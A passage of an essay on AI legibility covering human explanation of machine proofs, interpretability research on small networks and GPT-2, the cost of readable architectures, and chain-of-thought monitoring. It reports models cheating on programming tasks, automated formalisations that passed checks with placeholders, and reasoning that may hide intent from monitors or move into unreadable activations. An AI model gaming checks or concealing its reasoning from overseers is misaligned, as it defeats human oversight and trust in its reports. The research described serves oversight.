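The best-documented case of people explaining a machine's proof began in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. The model constructed arrangements that exceed this limit, using methods from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day, which verified the argument and put it into terms that other mathematicians could use. They wrote that people had needed to discuss, simplify and improve the model's proof.

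In August an unreleased version of Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function, and Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof and restated it concisely for experts. This is the company's own account, though two outside specialists also examined the paper.

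Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, whom Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος also cites, compares two other results, both by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who works with AI. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later he presented a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s with special properties, but with no indication of how it had been achieved.

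Mathematicians have explained some machine results quickly, but these cases don't show what share of the October results they could explain. The unit-distance problem was famous enough to bring nine leading experts together. If each of the 372 groups of results took nine people a month, the total would be 279 person-years. The profession could manage that over a few years if no new results arrived. But on 26 October OpenAI announced three more major results, including a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding this proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot yet check or learn from it.

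Competition affects this pace. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it applied its model to the most famous open problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Without rivals, a company might have released its results more slowly and with better explanations. However, mathematicians can study a published proof for as long as they like, whatever the companies do next, because a correct proof doesn't become outdated as an AI model does.

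### Certified in a day

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The next day two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the formal statement of the original hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge also claims a more general version, which the organisations' statement did not cover.

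Certifying the proof had taken a day, but in December James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that nobody yet fully understood it. Alpöge himself has said that some of Claude's advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude AI Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University answers "Not yet" when asked whether he understands the proof, though he expects that a proof good enough for the computer will satisfy him too.

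At ten seconds a line, one person could read the proof's 17 million lines in about 24 working years, and a hundred people could do it in three months. They would probably need much longer, because formal code spells out small steps and does little to show which ones matter. Still, the proof about Pythagorean triples is over 800,000 times longer than this code, which takes up about 239 million bytes. The widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for the Riemann proof comes from a footnote in Alpöge's note. He has said it was a joke and apologised for it.

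There are also signs that people will be able to grasp the proof's main idea. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports Alpöge's summary that mathematicians already have a proof of a similar statement about functions. That proof relies on a feature called multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers, so Claude replaced it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Number theorists already know both concepts, which gives them a starting point. They will understand the proof much better if they can find a shorter route along the same lines, as the companion paper did for Erdős's problem. If the argument depends on millions of separate details, they may understand the plan but have too many cases to read, as with the four-colour theorem.

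### The people who would do the explaining

All this work needs trained mathematicians. In the July 2026 essay *Automation Without Understanding*, Jun-Yong Park argues that the United States is losing them just as machines begin to do original mathematics. Park writes, "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." A library can keep a proof, but only people who have spent years learning to judge arguments can interpret it, test it and build on it. Once their institutions stop training successors, nobody can quickly replace them.

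Proof-checking software depends on these people too. One team set an automated system to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team finished a formalisation only by assuming the two deepest results it needed. Readers who did not know what the definitions were supposed to mean could easily have mistaken either formalisation for a complete proof. People understood the disproof before anyone had fully certified it.

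Most of Park's evidence of decline concerns funding. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Park connects these cuts to government budgets and university restructuring, but also to the inference that if machines can do mathematics, there is no reason to pay people to do it. A government with no rivals would find that inference just as tempting. A laboratory that expected to understand its AI eventually, but stopped training mathematicians in the meantime, could end up with nobody able to do the work, even if it had unlimited time.

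Calegari thinks the fear that AI will exhaust whole fields is exaggerated, because solving a field's central problems leaves plenty to explore. He wants journals to give more weight to ideas and explanation, and universities to teach students to explain mathematics. Universities could adopt these proposals without waiting for AI companies to slow down, though they would have to pay people to explain results that a machine had already proved.

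## How far researchers have got with networks and brains they had time to study

Once training ends, a network's weights stop changing, so researchers can study an old network for as long as they like. If a shortage of time is the main obstacle, they should by now understand the mechanisms of some older networks well. They have explained one kind of very small network almost completely, but only a few behaviours of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

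### Adding numbers on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained each network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right, which meant it had learned a general method.

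The method resembles reading a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Each hour takes up 30° of the clock face, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° · cos 90° − sin 300° · sin 90° = 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87

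sin(300° + 90°) = sin 300° · cos 90° + cos 300° · sin 90° = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the angle of *c*. The right answer scores 1, and the one on the opposite side of the clock scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues found that the network used five circles. On these circles, consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart, so numbers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

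This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five circles from the network, it did no better than chance, and when they removed everything else of that kind, it did slightly better than when intact. The network has roughly 230,000 weights, but people can understand it because one formula and five whole numbers describe nearly everything it does.

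### A second algorithm for the same sums

Similar networks do not always learn this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied a part of the network called attention, which moves information between positions in the input and lets the network multiply values from two positions. Without working attention, the networks tended to use another method, which the researchers named Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes Clock networks as adding the two angles and Pizza networks as adding the two points.

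On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1 o'clock, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction midway between 12 and 1. 6 and 7 also add up to 1 o'clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The network can therefore find the sum by checking which line the midpoint is nearest to.

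The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness:

Pizza score = |cos(half the angle between the two numbers)| × Clock score

When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, half the angle between them is 90°. The cosine of 90° is zero, so every answer scores zero. Networks reduce these errors by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

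A wrong explanation can fit a network's outputs fairly well. In one Pizza network, the Clock formula still explained about 75% of the variation in scores, compared with 99% for the Pizza formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found a similar overlap in artificial data, where each algorithm's formulas explained 81% of the variation that the other produced. Nanda and colleagues reported 95%, well above these figures, and their removal tests support their explanation. But an explanation that accounts for 80% of a larger model's behaviour could still describe the wrong algorithm.

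*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing at a more general level. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer belongs to every group's set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, a number below 15 must be 8 if it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. If the argument is right, researchers who could inspect every weight took over two years to find a simpler description that covers both algorithms, but that description made the networks easier to understand.

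### GPT-2 after seven years

The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, over 500 times as many as the adding network, and anyone can download it.

Researchers usually explain a network one behaviour at a time by looking for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces the behaviour. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) describes two well-known examples. One completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Some of the network's attention units detect that Tom's name appears twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name, Anna. The second circuit works on sentences about a period of years, where the final year has to be later than the first.

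To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the whole network scores "Anna" 3 points higher than "Tom", and the circuit alone scores it 2.7 points higher, the circuit accounts for 90% of the difference. That figure covers only one behaviour and doesn't measure how much of GPT-2's overall behaviour people can explain.

There doesn't appear to be a published figure for the share of a network's behaviours that researchers have explained, and it isn't obvious how to calculate one. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) worked with twelve behaviours of the smallest GPT-2, but nobody knows whether a complete list of the model's behaviours would contain hundreds or millions, or where one behaviour ends and the next begins. Nick Cammarata estimates that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, but that estimate concerns the network's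 parts, and someone who knows what each part responds to may still not know how the parts work together.

A better measure would be to run the explanation in place of the network on ordinary text and count how often it produced the same next word. An explanation that covered only the two circuits above would score very badly, because few sentences involve them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most detailed circuit studies still concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and that there is a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 and explaining planning or deception in the most capable systems.

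### What circuit tracing leaves out

Researchers at Anthropic have tried the replacement test on larger models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, started from the problem that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in representing many. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model using features, which are patterns that often match a recognisable concept. Training minimised

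(copying error)² + *λ* × (penalty for using many features at once)

so that only a few features would be active for any word. A related method, the sparse autoencoder, finds features by reconstructing a model's activations, whereas this one imitates the calculations that produce them.

For a small language model with 18 layers, the largest replacement had 10 million features and a copying error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at a time, and an error of 21.7%. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. The 18-layer replacement chose the same next word as the original in 50% of tests. The researchers had left out cases where the original was wrong or gave its choice a probability of at least 80%, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher. The replacement also used the original's attention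 layers unchanged, so it was not a complete explanation even when the two agreed.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the copying errors back as separate items that nobody could interpret. They then drew a graph of how features influenced one another and the answer. They could usually remove about nine-tenths of the items while losing only a fifth of the explained behaviour, but the graph often still had hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections.

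The missing attention layers can hide the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the choice to a feature that had marked B as correct. It didn't show how B came to be marked as correct. On some simple sentences, older methods explained this kind of step better.

When the method works, it can reveal real intermediate steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model first represented Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which strongly supports the explanation.

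Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in fairly simple contexts. They called the method a stepping stone and expected to replace it, so these results don't show how much of the model people could eventually explain.

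### Words a model could say but doesn't

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers described another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect what the model said then or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

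Researchers used *J* to convert activations into a ranked list of words that the model was disposed to output. The J-space contains the activations that combine a small number of these word patterns, usually about 25.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. The researchers found the pattern for "nine" in the middle layers and the pattern for "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby".

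The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but when the researchers suppressed it most heavily, the model's accuracy on questions that needed two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. The model could still classify text and write fluently. Anthropic says most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't involve the J-space.

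Reading these words falls well short of understanding the mechanism, because a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model related them. The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, so it would not identify a concept that people have no word for. It also finds little readable content in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether the method fails there or those layers contain nothing of this kind.

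The J-space may be more useful for detecting problems. In a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly during an ordinary request to write a credit-card checker. But the researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, because bad behaviour that training had made automatic might bypass it.

### Giving the work to AI agents

If this research is mainly short of labour, AI agents could do much more of it. Khadka trained one program to find circuits in GPT-2 by removing connections while preserving a behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the program recovered known circuits for behaviours it had not trained on, but a separate search for each behaviour found smaller circuits and used less compute.

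*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks that involved finding and using features. The best agents came close to human experts at finding features that distinguished a concept from similar ones. They did much worse at using features to change what the model wrote.

Judging the agents' work is also difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that seemed competitive with earlier analyses by people, but found that its agreement with them hid problems with the evaluation. For example, a language model might have learned the published explanation in training and repeated it. The published explanation might also be incomplete, and an agent that found a better one would then score lower.

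Agents can also help check interpretability research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built one that examines a study's code and data as well as the written paper. It agreed with human judges over 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This is encouraging for the use of agents, but it also suggests that some accepted explanations may be wrong. People would still have to understand what the agents found.

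### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a diagram of their connections in 1986. Its nervous system seems like the ideal case of a small, fixed network that people have had plenty of time to study.

In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reported that the original diagram had a major gap in its coverage of the nerve cord along the worm's underside. Earlier studies had filled this gap by assuming that some neurons were typical of others. The paper also warned that wiring alone might not be enough to explain how a nervous system works.

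In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the 90,902 ordered pairs possible among the worm's 302 neurons. Signals spread differently from what models based on anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also communicate outside the connections in the wiring diagram.

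Biologists can still predict some things from the wiring. In *The C. elegans Connectome Consists of Homogenous Circuits with Defined Functional Roles* (2016), Azulay, Itskovits and Zaslaver simulated signals on the wiring diagram. Their results suggested that some groups of neurons amplify signals or hold a short-term memory, while others coordinate movement. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reported that structure predicts function particularly well in the circuits for movement, and that highly connected neurons help organise activity across the brain. But it described the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

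The worm is weaker evidence of intrinsic opacity than these 40 years suggest, because biologists lacked much of the data. A wiring diagram without the strengths and effects of the connections is rather like a neural network without its weights. AI researchers can see everything in their networks, repeat an input exactly and rule out signals that travel outside the network's connections. GPT-2 is a better test because missing data can't be the reason so much of it remains unexplained.

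### Too hard, or too little work?

Slow progress on GPT-2 would suggest that it is intrinsically hard to understand if many people had worked hard on it with good tools, but there is no reliable count of how much work has been done. The model has been available for seven years, but circuit tracing dates from 2025 and the J-space method from 2026. Most researchers also have more urgent models to study, partly because companies keep releasing new ones, so GPT-2 may not have had much attention.

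The idea of explaining networks from the inside is older than these tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from 1992 that sorted a network's internal activity into a few states and described the network's decisions as steps between those states. This makes the slow progress look somewhat worse, although the networks of 1992 were very different from GPT-2.

One could separate the two explanations by measuring how quickly extra work reduces the part of GPT-2 that people can't explain, using the replacement test on ordinary text with no borrowed layers. The following figures are invented:

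| Person-years of work | Unexplained, if progress continues | Unexplained, if progress stalls at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 40 | 32% | 35% |
| 80 | 26% | 32.5% |
| 160 | 20% | 31% |

After 20 person-years, continued progress and an eventual stall would look the same. If each doubling of effort kept removing a fifth of what remained unexplained, researchers would get down to 5% after about 13,000 person-years. A thousand people could do that in 13 years, so the opacity would be contingent even though almost nobody would pay to remove it today. If progress stalled with 30% unexplained, more work of the same kind would not help.

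Progress might still stall because of the method, just as Cammarata partly blames poor tools for his early failure with GPT-2 XL. A stall would be good evidence of intrinsic difficulty only if several quite different methods stopped at about the same point.

Researchers would also have to record how long the explanation is, because reproducing 95% of GPT-2's choices with a few thousand pages of rules would mean much more than doing it with tens of millions of rules that did not simplify.

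Comparing designs would help too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three kinds of circuit in six models and found that larger models were not always harder to interpret. The circuits were concentrated in one or two attention units and gave more consistent results in models whose attention units share some components, while they were more spread out in similar-sized models without this sharing. Engineers introduced the sharing to make models cheaper to run, so the improvement in interpretability was accidental. Six models are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that some of the difficulty of interpreting models comes from particular designs.

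AI agents could provide the labour for a much larger test on GPT-2. If thousands of agents using today's methods quickly increased the share of the model that people could explain, the main obstacle would have been a lack of labour. If they stalled where human researchers had, the cause could be either GPT-2 itself or the methods the agents had learned from people, and researchers would need new methods to tell which.

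## What it costs to build AI that people can read

Developers can train a network to be easier to read from the start, rather than trying to explain it after training, as researchers have with GPT-2. Several teams have trained such networks, but these were usually weaker than ordinary ones or needed more computing to match them. Whether competition explains why AI systems are hard to read depends partly on how large this disadvantage is and whether it grows as systems become more capable.

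### One ratio and three cases

The legibility cost is the least computing needed for a readable system, divided by the least needed for an unrestricted system of equal capability. If this ratio is close to 1, opacity is due to neglect, because developers could build readable systems with little extra computing and haven't taken the trouble.

If the ratio is well above 1 but finite, whether a laboratory builds the readable system depends on how patient it is and whether it has rivals. Suppose the computing a laboratory can afford doubles every year. At a ratio of 100, it could build the readable system log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years after it could have built the unrestricted one. At a ratio of 1,000, the wait would be about ten years. A patient laboratory without rivals could wait that long, but a company with rivals would lose its customers long before then.

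The ratio might also grow without limit as capability rises. If it grew slowly, readable systems would stay feasible for a long time. But computing power can't keep doubling for ever, so at some level of capability a readable system would need more of it than anyone could ever build. Opacity would then be intrinsic at that level, as it would be if no readable design existed there.

The ratio depends on what "readable" means. A system may cost much less to build if people need to understand only its reasons for each decision, rather than its whole mechanism. The ratio also leaves out the time people spend reading the system, which could take more resources than building it.

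### Networks made mostly of zeros

The clearest measurement comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zero weight is the same as no connection, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

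Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention unit then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

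Another circuit detects whether a list of numbers sits inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this mechanism to predict, before trying any such cases, that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close the brackets wrongly. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

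Each of these circuits took a researcher about a day of work, but the researchers had chosen three that looked simple. The models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Even at 100 times, Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 would have come to $895 billion.

Better engineering could reduce this ratio, though Gao and colleagues think the method can never become as efficient as ordinary training. Modern chips are fast because they multiply large, full blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way and about 60 trillion otherwise. A network with scattered zeros either wastes the fast circuits on multiplying by zero or uses the slow ones. Even a chip designed for such networks would need extra space for wiring to carry each weight separately. The ratio is above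 1 because of these hardware limits, which have nothing to do with the human mind and apply only to this way of making networks readable.

It is harder to tell whether the ratio grows with capability. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the same number of non-zero weights, the models became more capable and easier to read. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

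The circuits may also be incorrect. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the models really compute. Gao and colleagues had themselves reported that the circuits fail a stricter test, in which researchers swap activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. If the critics are right, a developer could spend 100 times as much and get a clear but incorrect explanation.

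Later work has made the models easier to read without much reducing the computing they need. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many of the surviving weights one at a time, which is rarely possible in an ordinary network. But in November 2026, a year after the original experiment, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described the method as needing substantially more computing and as hard to scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights.

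### Cheaper methods that explain less

Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once and leave the weights alone. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons but uses at most eight of them for any word, so each neuron has to specialise. One fires at the moral of a story, for example, and another at loud noises.

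A second model tested how clear the neurons were by describing what activated each one, then using the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new passages. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted stories equally well. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Korznikov and colleagues stress that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same performance. However, that comparison starts from a model that is already sparse. The ordinary model with equal performance had 1,024 neurons per layer, and the readable one needed eight times as many. The increase in computation could be less than eightfold if chips could skip the idle neurons.

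The company Guide Labs claims a much smaller penalty for a much larger model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Before the model produces a word, its activations pass through a layer of more than 33,000 concepts that the company derived from millions of documents. Each concept adds a known amount to the score of each possible word, so a user can see which concepts raised a word's score and turn them up or down. The company trained versions with and without this layer, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. It reports that the layer imposes a "small, fixed" penalty that doesn't grow with scale, and that larger models match human concepts better.

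If this result holds up, it is good evidence that some kinds of readability require almost no loss of efficiency. But the company is assessing its own product, and it describes the penalty as a shift in the formulas for using computing efficiently, not as a ratio of the computing needed for equal capability. Steerling-8B also scored within about 10% of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This shows that it is competitive, but not exactly how much efficiency is lost to readability, since the other models both performed better and used more computing.

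Most of the network below the concept layer is ordinary, so users can see that a concept affected the answer but not how the model decided that the concept applied. The model also has a channel for whatever the 33,000 concepts don't cover. If a more capable system relied on concepts that people lack, those concepts would end up in that channel, and the readable part would explain less of what the system did.

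| Method | What people can read | Model | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Whole circuits for simple tasks | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
| Sparse activations (Korznikov and colleagues) | Single neurons, and circuits for single predictions | Five layers, children's stories | Eight times as many neurons per layer |
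| Concept layer (Madsen and colleagues) | The last step, from concepts to words | 8 billion weights | A "small, fixed" penalty |

In these three examples, the sacrifice is smallest where people can read the least of the mechanism. The methods differ in too many other ways to establish a rule, but a small sacrifice for one kind of readability doesn't imply a small sacrifice for another.

### When correct answers became harder to check

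Training can also make a model's written work less readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, with no reward for clarity. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes and took longer than they had with the original model's solutions.

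Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to judge whether solutions were correct. Half the time they rewarded the large model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and half the time for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. By the end, people could check the large model's honest solutions as well as at the start, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. It is a loss of accuracy, so it can't be converted directly into a ratio of computing power.

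They warn that this tax may be overstated. One model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best, and a second could turn the solution into a proof that people can follow. This might avoid almost all of the tax. The proof would be enough for people to verify the solution, but it would not necessarily show them how the first model found it.

Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing. With one at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak model whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect a verifier can be too limited for this kind of training, although they couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause. If they are right, teaching a system to write for human readers might stop working once the system is too far ahead of those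 readers.

### Why developers leave the chain of thought alone

The most important readable feature of today's AI systems, the written chain of thought, came about largely by accident. Reasoning models work better when they write out intermediate steps, so people can read part of what they are doing without a special design. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had another model read the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini to detect cheating on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than monitoring only o3-mini's actions, even though the monitor was the weaker model.

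OpenAI tries to keep its models' written reasoning informative by rewarding the results and leaving the reasoning itself unsupervised. Pachocki explains that training then doesn't directly reward hiding bad intentions in the text. If developers punished suspicious passages, they could end up with a model that still behaved badly but wrote nothing suspicious. He says OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable. A secondary aim was to stop others from copying the model by training on its reasoning.

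This restraint also means that developers give up a way to correct the model's reasoning, and users can't see the text that led to their answer. It doesn't guarantee that the text stays readable, either. According to the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, heavy training on results may make chains of thought drift away from ordinary English, and some models already use words in odd ways. It isn't clear how much this has hindered monitoring so far.

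### How far the text can be trusted

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being fully faithful. For example, a model might misdescribe how it did a sum but still write down its plan to delete a file.

The reasoning given by Anthropic's model that claimed to have calculated a cosine was unfaithful, but the evidence on monitoring has been more positive. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but says that it misses some misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues developed a way to measure how well a model can be monitored. In one type of test, researchers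 intervene, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a reader of the reasoning can tell that the hint affected the answer. Guan and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile under new training methods or further scaling.

The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that monitoring the model's chain of thought is substantially less effective than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. This comparison covers only two models, but it weakens the hope that reasoning will stay readable as models improve.

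### Reasoning without words

A language model has a fixed number of layers and normally runs through them once for each word it writes. A calculation that needs more steps in a row than there are layers therefore has to go through the text at some point, which is why chains of thought on hard problems are informative.

A developer could remove this constraint by letting the network run its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. The model could then do a long calculation without producing a readable step. This might also be more efficient, because a word chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits of information, while 10,000 activations at 16 bits each could carry up to 160,000. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much extra computing a model needs because it has to fit its intermediate results into words. If the amount turned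 out to be large, developers with rivals would be under pressure to abandon written reasoning.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses a technique of this kind, called recurrent depth. Mowshowitz writes that news of the design briefly made the situation look worse than it was, and that Pachocki moved quickly to correct misunderstandings that might have led other companies to give up on readable reasoning. Astra still writes chains of thought, but if a future model did all its reasoning in activations, people would have to rely on methods such as Anthropic's J-space, which can recover some unspoken words but not how the model relates them.

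### Which of Pachocki's reasons would remain without a race

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on chains of thought. They differ in how much a developer could do about them.

Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, so it also ends up supervising some text it wanted to leave alone. This problem comes mostly from how the company uses its models. It could keep private reasoning strictly separate from communication, or use the models in simpler settings. Either change might make the models less useful, but a developer without rivals could accept that.

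Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, which looks much more like a result of capability itself. A model that can plan how to persuade a customer or edit an essay has most of the skills needed to choose what its reasoning reveals, and a developer would struggle to remove one ability without damaging the others. But training still affects whether a model has any reason to use that ability to hide something, and OpenAI has reported that models' reasoning is generally understandable and easy to monitor at present.

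Finally, better initial training lets models do more without writing anything down. Suppose an older model solves 80 problems out of 100 with written reasoning and 30 without it, so it needs the text for 50 of them. If a newer model solves 95 with written reasoning and 85 without, it needs the text for only 10. The newer model may write just as much, but people have less reason to trust that the text contains the steps that mattered.

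This too comes from capability, at least as companies now build models. But a developer could choose a smaller network that has to write out more of its reasoning, and give it more time to reach the same result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies how monitorability changes with both the initial training and the amount of reasoning, which such a developer would need to know. The extra computing would be a legibility cost in the strict sense. The loss of readable reasoning would be contingent as long as a smaller network could reach the same capability by writing more, but intrinsic for any abilities that required a network large enough to solve the problem without writing out its reasoning.

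Pachocki doesn't think the problems are necessarily impossible to solve. He hopes that a better understanding of how different training goals interact will help, and he wants to train monitors that read activations as well as text. Such a monitor might warn people about a dangerous plan, but it would help them understand the plan only if it could also explain what it had found.

### No measurements far above human level

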